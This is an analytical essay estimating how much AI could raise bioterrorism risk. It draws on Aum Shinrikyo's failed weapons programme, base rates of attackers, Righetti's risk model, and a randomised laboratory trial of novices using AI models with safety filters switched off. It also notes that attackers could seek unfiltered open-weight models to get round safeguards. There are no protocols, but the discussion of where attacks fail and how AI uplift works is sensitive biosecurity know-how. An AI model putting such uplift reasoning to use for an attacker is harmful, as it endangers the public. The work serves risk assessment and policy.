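Even if it removed no steps, a tool that helps everyone would help the weak most in relative terms. Suppose it triples the odds of success at each step, raising the weak group's chance from 10% to 25%, the middling group's from 50% to 75% and the strong group's from 90% to 96%. With eight steps, the weak actors' expected successes rise about 1,500-fold, from 0.01 to 15. The strong actors' rise only from 4.3 to 7.5, while the middling actors' rise from 3.9 to 100, which makes middling groups the main danger.

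In TIME, Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since credited AI companies with taking pandemics seriously but objected that the field concentrates too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist". They think this focus leaves states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined, and that pandemic viruses are a poor stand-in for other threats. The toy model supports their concern about groups as long as an attack takes many steps. If AI reduced the chain to three steps of equal difficulty, weak actors would account for 88% of the successes, and focusing on lone attackers would be easier to defend.

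## Aum Shinrikyo and how rare willing attackers are

Bostrom guessed how many people would commit mass destruction and Sotos tried a range of values, but neither had data on actual attackers. The best-documented group to have attempted mass destruction is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that worked on biological weapons for years without success, then killed passengers on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* uses those findings to judge how hard bioterrorism is.

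### From a yoga studio to the subway

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

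The violence also grew in stages. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Members killed the dead man's best friend when he tried to leave, and a few months later they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 the sect spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to make a biological weapon.

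Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and some of its members had relevant training. The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Between 1990 and 1993, members released large quantities of material in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, the releases harmed no one, including the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Asahara, the sect's leader, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

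The chemical programme was more successful. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin, a nerve agent, on several subway trains. CFR's *Aum Shinrikyo* gives the US State Department's count of 12 dead and about 6,000 people who sought medical attention, while Transformer gives 14 dead and 50 severely injured. The crude method of release limited the casualties.

Aum shows that a group can want mass death and work towards it for years. It is less clear whether Aum wanted human extinction. According to *who shapes global risk*, Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they expected outsiders to start a nuclear war and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan. If he is right, estimates should count Aum among the groups that might kill thousands or millions, but not among those that might try to kill everyone.

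Even the number of attackers is ambiguous. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, and many ordinary members probably helped without knowing it. An analyst could therefore count one malicious group, a dozen malicious people, or one malicious person for every 800 members. A survey of the yoga studio's first customers would have found none of these. The inner circle became willing to attack over several years, and each crime made it harder for them to leave. In his argument from large numbers, Bostrom instead treats willingness as something a person either has or lacks.

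The police had chances to intervene. In 1990 they arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The others expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities, so the police interrupted the programme without knowing it existed. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the releases, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Aum's work was sizeable and messy, and its long escape from detection suggests that even an expensive project can go unnoticed.

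### Why money and training were not enough

The main obstacle to the atomic bomb was enriched uranium, but Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University (2024), argues that for biological weapons it is knowledge, and that even a thorough understanding of civilian biology does not easily carry over. Much of the knowledge that matters is tacit, meaning practical skill that people acquire by working alongside others who already have it. A written procedure leaves out much of this skill and usually needs adjusting before it works in a different laboratory.

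Aum's experience fits her argument. The head of its programme knew about viruses but had little practical experience with bacteria, which the sect was trying to grow. Danzig said at the launch of his report that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist making a chemical weapon can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

One failed group is weak evidence for a general rule, though. Bleek blames Aum's failure as much on its incompetence as on the difficulty of the task, and he warns that later groups may be more competent. He also thinks that Aum probably never obtained a dangerous strain, and that even with one it would probably have failed to grow it, handle it safely or spread it.

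As in Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps, a tool that removed one of these obstacles would have left Aum facing the others. A tool that made all of the obstacles much easier to overcome could have helped Aum far more.

Whether AI can be that kind of tool depends partly on which kind of tacit knowledge an attacker lacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal forms. Roughly, weak tacit knowledge is what someone could write down but hasn't, somatic knowledge is bodily skill, and communal knowledge exists only within a group of practitioners. A chatbot should find the weak form easiest to supply. It might also partly replace the colleagues whom a secretive group cannot ask for help. It cannot practise a physical skill for someone, although the University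 of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* raises the possibility that interactive training and automation will weaken this barrier too.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of researchers, accepts that AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new tools create new problems, which require new expertise.

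*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further and argues that safety assessments which rely on the tacit-knowledge barrier create a false sense of security. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. But Danzig would expect a recipe to work in chemistry. The man's manifesto also recommended biological weapons, and Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he could make one.

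Direct tests have given mixed results. In 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, tested how well AI models troubleshoot practical laboratory problems in virology. According to Transformer, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggests that people may call such knowledge tacit only because nobody can remember so many scattered facts without years of experience.

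Someone who knows the answer may still be unable to do the laboratory work. Another non-profit, Active Site, asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either a mid-2025 AI model or the internet alone. Only 5% to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model gave no significant advantage.

If the two groups were about equal in size, only four or five people in each succeeded. That is too few to rule out a doubling of the success rate, so the trial is consistent with an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that by mid-2025 AI models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Two earlier studies cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also found no significant benefit, but one scored the accuracy of people's answers and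 the other the viability of their attack plans, so neither provides much evidence about practical skill. The models in all these trials are now old, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model.

### Counting the willing

The most obvious way to estimate the malicious share is to count past attempts. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 130 involved biological agents, including 48 by individuals acting alone. In an older count, Seth Carus found only 14 cases in the twentieth century in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon. In eight of those cases, they acquired one. Bleek knows of just two non-state efforts to make and release an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001.

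If such cases occur at random, a count of 14 means the underlying rate is probably between 8 and 24 per century. This statistical uncertainty is fairly small, and the choice of which population to divide the count by matters far more.

| Population that produced the 14 cases | Assumed average size | Cases per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 3 billion | 0.00005 |
| People with a scientific education | 10 million | 0.014 |
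| Specialists with the right skills | 100,000 | 1.4 |

The first and last rates differ by a factor of 30,000, though both use the same 14 cases. The first is too low for specialists if most people never considered an attack because they knew they could not manage one. The last is too high if most of the 14 were not specialists, and Aum's trouble with bacteria suggests that even the better-trained attackers often lacked that expertise. Strictly, Aum shouldn't count towards the malicious share, because it never became a capable actor. A list of attempts mixes willing but incapable people with the much smaller group the risk formula counts, who are both willing and capable.

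Such lists also omit plots that nobody discovered, and Righetti suspects that they record successes more reliably than failures. Nearly all the people listed sought agents that do not cause epidemics. Terrorists have never started a pandemic, but even if the true risk were 6% a year, there would be a 5% chance of going 50 years without one.

Murder provides far more cases to study than groups like Aum Shinrikyo do. The United States has 5 to 8 homicides per 100,000 people per year, which Righetti uses to show that serious violence is rare even before narrowing it to mass killing. Most murderers want to kill a particular person, so mass murder of strangers is a closer comparison to a catastrophic attack. If a country of 330 million people had ten such mass murders a year, the rate would be 0.03 per million people per year. Buying a gun takes no scientific skill, so this rate measures ordinary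 people's willingness separately from their ability.

Murder statistics may be a poor guide to who would start an epidemic. A shooting takes an afternoon, whereas an attempt to make a virus, as Righetti defines it, takes at least a month of effort. Some groups also have a reason to avoid contagious diseases, which could infect their own side. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread. But a lone attacker may have no side to protect, and some people who would never shoot a stranger, and so do not appear in murder statistics, might help to end humanity.

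Torres looks for these people with a thought experiment. Imagine a button that instantly kills every human being. Anyone who would press it is an apocalyptic agent, whatever weapon they might really use. *who shapes global risk* describes the kinds of people Torres has in mind:

- believers who want to hasten a prophesied end, such as James Ellison, who led an American militia and hoped that a race war would bring about the Second Coming
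- negative utilitarians who would end all life to end suffering
- radical environmentalists such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which favoured a pandemic because it would spare other species
- individuals with private hatreds, such as Eric Harris, one of the Columbine High School killers, who wrote that he wanted to kill mankind.

The test identifies motives, but it can't show how common they are, because nobody knows how many people hold these views or how many of them mean it. Pressing a button is also effortless, so it would attract people who would never spend months in a laboratory. If Juergensmeyer is right that Aum's members expected to survive, the test would exclude them, even though they spent years trying to make a biological weapon. Justin Meggitt warns that groups such as ISIS use apocalyptic language to recruit members or to keep them through hard times, so an analyst who takes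 it literally will count too many would-be destroyers.

None of these methods can show whether the share of malicious actors is stable. British election data suggest that extremism grows when people feel threatened. If so, a war or an economic collapse could raise the share everywhere at once, and no count of past cases would reveal this shared uncertainty.

### Whether motive and skill go together

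David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, thinks people should begin by asking why there is so little terrorism. He told Transformer that most people do not want to commit it because "they're busy", and that the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, adds that having the skill does not necessarily make people want to use it. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. This evidence can rule out a high malicious share but not a low one. At that rate, people who earned such doctorates after 2001 would have accumulated about 3 million person-years by 2026. Even if none of them has attacked anyone,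 their true rate could be as high as one attack per million person-years, about three times the rate at which Righetti thinks people with biology doctorates try to make a virus.

Amodei suspects that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs through the post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the anthrax letters. Amodei thinks such people become famous because they are so unusual. He fears that AI will give an expert's ability to a "disturbed loner" who has the motive but lacks the discipline to learn. *Dark Speculation* (2025) credits Holden Karnofsky with the similar idea that there is almost no overlap between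 people able to make a biological weapon and people who want to use one.

Even if motive and skill were unrelated, we could still expect few people to have both. Suppose one person in a million is willing, as Bostrom suggests, and 100,000 of the world's eight billion people have the skill. The expected number of people with both would be 0.1, so there would most likely be nobody. The rarity of skilled attackers is therefore weak evidence that education or a good career restrains anyone. But it supports Amodei's main concern, because 8,000 people would be willing and nearly all of them would lack only the skill.

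Amodei also considers what he thinks is the best objection to his argument, that people who could carry out an attack may not bother. A disease might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. An attack would also take months of careful work, which demands more patience than most disturbed individuals have. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives can change and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown patience. He thinks an attack probably would not happen as soon as the ability became widespread, but he sees a serious risk once millions of people have had it for a few years.

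Aum suggests another limit to the protection that comes from few people having both motive and skill. A leader with the motive can recruit people with the training. Aum could not recruit people with enough practical experience, however, and AI might fill that gap.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, thinks future attackers may differ from past ones. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (jefftk, 2023), he points to people who believe that without humans the planet would be better off or there would be less suffering. They have no reason to attempt a small attack, which would cause misery without achieving their goal, so we would expect their absence from historical records while extinction is out of reach. They would start to matter only when a small group could plausibly kill everyone.

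Kaufman also thinks that these views are disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people who trust moral arithmetic, though he offers no survey to support this. If he is right, people who want to cause extinction would tend to be more skilled than average, and some would be careful enough to work in secret for years. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices, but mainly because sophisticated actors are more likely to succeed.

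Righetti's attempt rates also fall as training decreases, but this need not contradict Amodei, because the rates measure how many people would try to cause an epidemic, while Amodei is talking about how many would want to. Suppose one expert in a million and one novice in a million want to cause an epidemic. If half of these experts try, but only one in 50 of these novices does because the rest expect to fail, the experts' attempt rate is 25 times higher even though malice is equally common in both groups. If AI then convinces the novices that they would succeed, their attempt rate could rise up to 25-fold.

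When estimating the effect of wider access, the direction of the correlation may matter less than the size of the new group. Among 100,000 experts, a malicious share of 0.1 per million a year would produce an average of one attacker a century. If ten million more people became capable and had the same malicious share, they would add about one attacker a year.

| Newcomers' malicious share | Attackers expected |
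|---|---|
| Ten times lower than the experts' | One every nine years |
| The same | About one a year |
| Ten times higher | About ten a year |

Righetti's rates for biology doctorates and for the general public differ by a factor of 30. If the share of willing attackers were that much lower among the newcomers than among the experts, the number of attackers would still more than quadruple. If the share were 100 times lower, the number would double.

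## Righetti's estimate of AI-assisted lone attackers

Righetti's attempt rates are part of a larger calculation, the most explicit published estimate of how much AI could raise the risk from lone attackers. AI companies test whether their models can help people with dangerous biology, but the test scores don't directly measure the risk of an epidemic. Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, built a risk model to convert the scores into an estimate of that risk.

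Righetti defines a lone attacker as an individual or team of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. His model therefore excludes Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than five people working on its weapons. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

### Six inputs and three groups

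Righetti starts with the number of people who have the education and money to attempt an attack. He multiplies that number by the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as the police, and the share who would try in a given year. The last two inputs are the chance that a release starts an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

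In the risk formula, the first three inputs give the number of capable actors, n. The fourth is the malicious share, m, and the fifth is the success probability, s. Detection has no separate term because the third input already covers it. The model leaves out accidents.

He does the calculation separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology ("biologists"), people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering ("graduates"), and others who could afford the equipment. The table gives his central values, with arrows marking the changes in a scenario where AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra ten in every 100 graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, a panel rates graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

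| Input | Biologists | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
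| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti's estimates of the numbers of people rest on the firmest data. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to account for earlier year groups still of working age, giving older groups less weight because they were smaller and learned techniques that are now outdated. He then multiplies by 0.6 to count only those who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is close to 90,000, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

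The laboratory success rates are much less certain. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance of success and novices 0% to 5%. Righetti also used a survey he helped run with the Forecasting Research Institute, published in 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The survey answers implied about 11% for biologists and 1% for graduates. He settled on 20% for biologists and 1% for graduates.

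These rates depend heavily on how long attackers persist. Of the attackers who put in a month of work, Righetti expects about a third to keep going for three months and 8% for a year. By the survey's median answers, 85% of the successes among graduates would come from people who persist for at least six months. An AI model that only saved the most patient attackers some time would therefore raise the total number of successes only a little. To raise it much, the model would have to enable people who give up after three to six months to succeed before they quit.

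Righetti had no direct data on the practical obstacles, so he looked at other crimes. Two of the 32 plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War injured their target, and he uses that 6% as a lower limit. Eighteen of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded, which gives him an upper limit of 78%. He arrives at about 20% for novices in general, then raises it because anyone able to make a virus is probably more competent than average at everything else.

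It is unclear how far Righetti raises the success rate. He gives 50% for the relevant novices in the text, but 26% in some tables and 33% in others. The summary table also labels this row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which must be a mistake because the report defines the input as a success rate. Read literally, the label would imply 2.8 million capable actors in the AI scenario, nearly three times the total he reports.

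Righetti's attempt rate for graduates, 0.03 per million, is midway on a logarithmic scale between 0.01, the rate from past cases of biological terrorism, and about 0.1, the rate from attempts on American presidents. If graduates who would fail are as willing as those who would succeed, his rate implies 18 serious attempts in 30 years, but he judges that there were about two comparable cases. Public records may well miss the rest. Some experts told him that attempts involving the poison ricin in the United States are over 30 times as common as they appear in public records.

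The 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic combines three guesses that Righetti based largely on private conversations. He puts the chance that a suitable known virus exists at 40%, the chance that the attacker picks it at 50%, and the chance that it then spreads at 80%. The product is 16%, which he rounds up. He bases his range for the number of deaths, 100,000 to 10 million, on the history of natural epidemics.

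### What the model produces

In Righetti's simulations, the number of capable actors rises from 89,000 to 981,000 when AI passes both tests. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These death figures are averages over many possible years, nearly all of which would have no such epidemic.

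Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that AI with these abilities could cause what OpenAI's safety framework calls severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The estimate meets the threshold for deaths more clearly than the one for damage.

Multiplying the central values in the table gives slightly higher probabilities.

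| Group | Yearly risk now | Yearly risk with AI | Share of risk now | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.12% | 0.24% | 70% | 18% |
| Graduates | 0.04% | 0.87% | 23% | 63% |
| Others | 0.01% | 0.26% | 8% | 19% |
| All | 0.17% | 1.4% | | |

If the figure for the practical obstacles were 26% instead of 33%, the totals would be 0.16% and 1.1%, and the biologists' share would fall from 74% to 21%. If it were 50%, the totals would be 0.2% and 2.0%. These choices matter little compared with the width of Righetti's ranges.

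The change in who poses the risk is at least as important as the change in its size. At present, most of the risk comes from 150,000 biologists, many of whom work for employers who could screen them. In the AI scenario, the risk from biologists doubles, but more than four-fifths of the total comes from 220 million people whom nobody could screen in this way.

In the simulations, the number of capable actors grows 11-fold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable actors belong to groups that are less inclined to attack. The gap would be wider if Righetti had not doubled the attempt rates for graduates and others, which he did because people are more likely to try something they expect to succeed at. Without that doubling, the risk calculated from the table would reach 0.8% instead of 1.4%, so nearly half of the increase comes from a guess about motivation that a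 laboratory trial could not test.

The test of attack plans, by contrast, has no visible effect on the result. Righetti leaves the share who get past practical obstacles unchanged because he assumes that AI's help with planning roughly cancels out the newcomers' lower natural ability. His evidence doesn't show that the two effects are similar in size. If AI's help doubled that share for graduates and others, from 33% to 66%, the total would rise from 1.4% to 2.5%.

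In Righetti's simulations, raising a single input has a limited effect. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise to these levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### Medians, products and averages

Righetti got his probabilities by running 100,000 simulations, each of which drew a value for every input from its range, and reporting the median result. When ranges stretch much further upwards than downwards, as these do, this method gives a different answer from multiplying the central values, for two reasons.

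First, some of the central values are higher than the median of their own range. For example, the graduates' laboratory success rate has a central value of 1% and a range of 0.1% to 4%. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is roughly 0.6%, and half the simulated values would fall below it. Multiplying by 1% therefore gives a higher result than the median simulation.

The same effect appears in a second scenario, in which AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. Righetti raises the chance that a release starts an epidemic from 20% to 30%, which should raise the risk by half, but the median risk rises by only about a quarter, from 1.05% to 1.3%. His new range for the chance of an epidemic is 10% to 60%, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 24%. Expected deaths rise far more, to 52,000 a year, mainly because he assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many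 people.

The second reason works in the opposite direction. The medians of separate groups do not add up to the median of their total. Righetti's medians for the yearly chance of an attack, before allowing for whether it starts an epidemic, are 0.35% for biologists, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for others. These sum to 0.5%, but his median for the three groups combined is 1%. The combined median is higher because any of the three groups might turn out to be much more dangerous than expected.

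The best single number for a decision is the mean of the possible risks, which neither method gives. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should plan for 1%. If Righetti's simulated risks follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the range of 0.02% to 1.4% has a mean of about 0.4%, more than twice the median he reports. In the AI scenario, the mean is about 3% and the median is 1%.

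The difference is even larger for deaths. Righetti's 2,000 "expected" deaths a year is the median of his simulations, but a distribution with his range of 146 to 35,000 would have a mean of around 9,000. Most of that mean comes from a small chance that several inputs are near the top of their ranges at once. A reader who doubts those upper limits could reasonably stay closer to the medians, but the headline figures are lower than the means that Righetti's own ranges imply.

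### Eleven reviewers and a larger survey

Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to examine the model and enter their own values. In the AI scenario, their median estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and their estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

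This agreement is weaker support than it seems. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's figures and reasons before giving their own, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. The reviewers also disagreed more than the medians suggest. For some inputs, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's.

The six experts on their own expected a smaller change than Righetti did. Their median estimate of the number of capable actors rises nearly fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000, while their median estimate of the risk triples, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Like Righetti, they expect AI to increase the number of capable actors by a larger factor than it increases the risk.

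Some of Righetti's inputs came from a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute describes it as the largest study so far of expert views on AI and biological weapons. Participants also estimated the broader yearly risk, in 2028, of any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

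The experts' 0.3% is twice Righetti's 0.15%, but the survey's question covers organised groups, states and accidents as well as lone attackers, and it requires ten times as many deaths. Accidents alone might account for all of the 0.3%, since Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates imply a 0.14% to 1.4% chance each year that 14 laboratories working with altered influenza would together cause a pandemic. If both sets of numbers are right, little of the risk is left for deliberate attacks.

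The survey can't count as independent confirmation of the model either, because Righetti helped to run it, used its answers as evidence for his inputs, and recruited his five superforecasters from its participants. But the larger group had not seen his estimates, so its answers are a better check on anchoring than the reviewers'. Those answers varied widely, and on laboratory success even the middle range spanned several orders of magnitude.

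### How much safeguards would have to achieve

Righetti's scenarios describe the risk without new safeguards, so that governments and companies can judge how much such safeguards would help. He mentions filtering out dangerous answers, removing hazardous material from training data, and controlling access to models. He favours targeted measures like these over broad restrictions because he thinks the risk calls for action "but not overreaction".

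Safeguards would have to remove four-fifths of the risk to cancel the fivefold rise in the survey, from 0.3% to 1.5%. With the figures for Righetti's model in the table above (0.17% and 1.4%), the total would be about 0.3% if safeguards denied AI's help to nine out of ten would-be attackers. If half of them found a way around the safeguards, it would be about 0.8%.

The number of ordinary users the safeguards stop is therefore a poor measure of their value. People planning an attack have the most reason to look for a model without filters, and an open-weight model could give them one. A safeguard that stops 90% of casual requests might stop a much smaller share of requests from attackers. Measures outside the AI system, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, would still apply to attackers who used an unfiltered model.

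### A trial with 153 novices

Given o3's score against expert virologists, one of the survey's conditions may already hold, at least on written tests. Active Site tested laboratory work in a randomised trial, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. Righetti is one of the paper's senior authors.

The participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that together model the making of a virus.

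Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even so, a standard calculation from the trial's counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI that runs from a fall of ten percentage points to a rise of seven, which excludes the ten-point rise that Righetti's scenario requires. The AI models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not passed the first of Righetti's two tests, at least for novices with eight weeks to work.

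The AI group did better on other measures. 69% of it succeeded at keeping human cells alive, against 55% of the internet group. At 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

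For the complete sequence of three tasks, the same statistical model gives an uplift of 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35). If AI raised everyone's laboratory success rate in Righetti's model by that factor and changed nothing else, the yearly risk from the table would rise from 0.17% to 0.23%, with a range of 0.12% to 0.41%. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people would try.

The participants often asked poor questions or received wrong answers. The AI models frequently suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and novices could not easily recognise the mistakes. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure helped more than reading about it. People who used AI more did not do significantly better in the cell task, so more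 practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

The trial also suggests that Righetti's baseline may be too low. Righetti assumes that 1% of graduates could make a virus without AI, yet 6.6% of these novices completed the sequence with the internet alone. Using 6.6% for graduates in the table would raise the estimate of present risk from 0.17% to about 0.4%. But the novices worked under easier conditions than an attacker would. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested each task separately. They also paid the participants, who attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, whereas Righetti expects most attackers to give up within three months.

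### What forecasters made of the trial

Before they knew the results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters expected 8% and 16%.

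Experts like these supply much of the evidence for the laboratory success rates in models such as Righetti's. One trial with small groups can't establish that virologists usually overestimate novices, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that technical knowledge makes someone good at predicting how beginners will perform.

Forecasters changed their views of the wider danger only slightly after learning the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This question did include accidents, and it counted any outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

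Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without. The median forecast of the outbreak risk rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Righetti's scenario adds about 0.9 points for a trial result half as large. Some of the difference comes from the higher death toll and from the trial's simpler tasks. But the forecasters also seem to think that success in a supervised laboratory is less likely to lead to real attacks than Righetti thinks it is.

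Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because later models may make fewer errors and novices may learn to use them better. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a repeat with 2026 models to find a 7% success rate in the AI group, rising to 11% by 2030. Without such a repeat, nobody knows whether newer models have reached Righetti's threshold.

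### Groups and states outside the model

Hersman and Nelson object that the field is preoccupied with the lone virus terrorist. This applies more to how people use Righetti's estimate than to the estimate itself. Righetti limits his model to lone attackers, says that states and organised groups need separate analysis, and suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could change their prospects the most, but this doesn't imply that they are the greatest danger.

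A rough comparison shows how much risk the model might miss by leaving out groups. Righetti cites the earlier expert panel's judgement that a somewhat capable group would have a 40% to 50% chance of making a virus. If such a group did as well as his biologists on the remaining steps, each attempt would have about a 6% chance of starting an epidemic. One group attempt every 35 years would then pose as much risk as all lone attackers do at present. To match the risk from lone attackers in the AI scenario, groups would have to try about once every four years, or every nine years if AI also doubled their chance of making the virus.

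Nobody knows how often such groups will appear. Aum Shinrikyo shows that one attempt in several decades is plausible. But the cult failed at a task that did not involve a contagious disease, which suggests that 6% may be too high for a group like it.

The trial is little help here because its participants were novices working alone. Hong and colleagues note that trained researchers have worked successfully with AI in other studies, and suggest that experts are better at asking precise questions and spotting wrong answers. If the same is true of people who intend harm, a group with a few experienced scientists could gain more from the same AI model than the novices did.

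## A small share of a very large number of AI users

Righetti's model starts with people who have the money and education to make a virus. AI companies deal with a much larger group, everyone who uses their models. According to OpenAI figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. If one in ten million of those users tried to cause a catastrophe in a given year, that would be 120 people.

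Most of those 120 would fail, because very few ChatGPT users could make a virus. The rest lack money, a laboratory, practical skills or the patience for months of secret work, and a chatbot supplies none of these directly. The table assumes that one in ten would-be attackers could afford the equipment, and that Righetti's rates for people without a science degree apply to them, first without AI and then with a model that passes both of his tests.

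| Share of users who would try | People | Of these, capable without AI | Capable with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100 million | 12 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.2 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |

Bostrom's guess about mass destruction corresponds to the first row of the table or higher, and Righetti's attempt rate for the general public corresponds to the third, so these two published figures differ by a factor of a hundred. The number of capable people also depends on who the people are. If the 12 of the 120 people who could afford the equipment all had science degrees, 0.4 of them would be capable under Righetti's AI scenario, eleven times as many as in the table.

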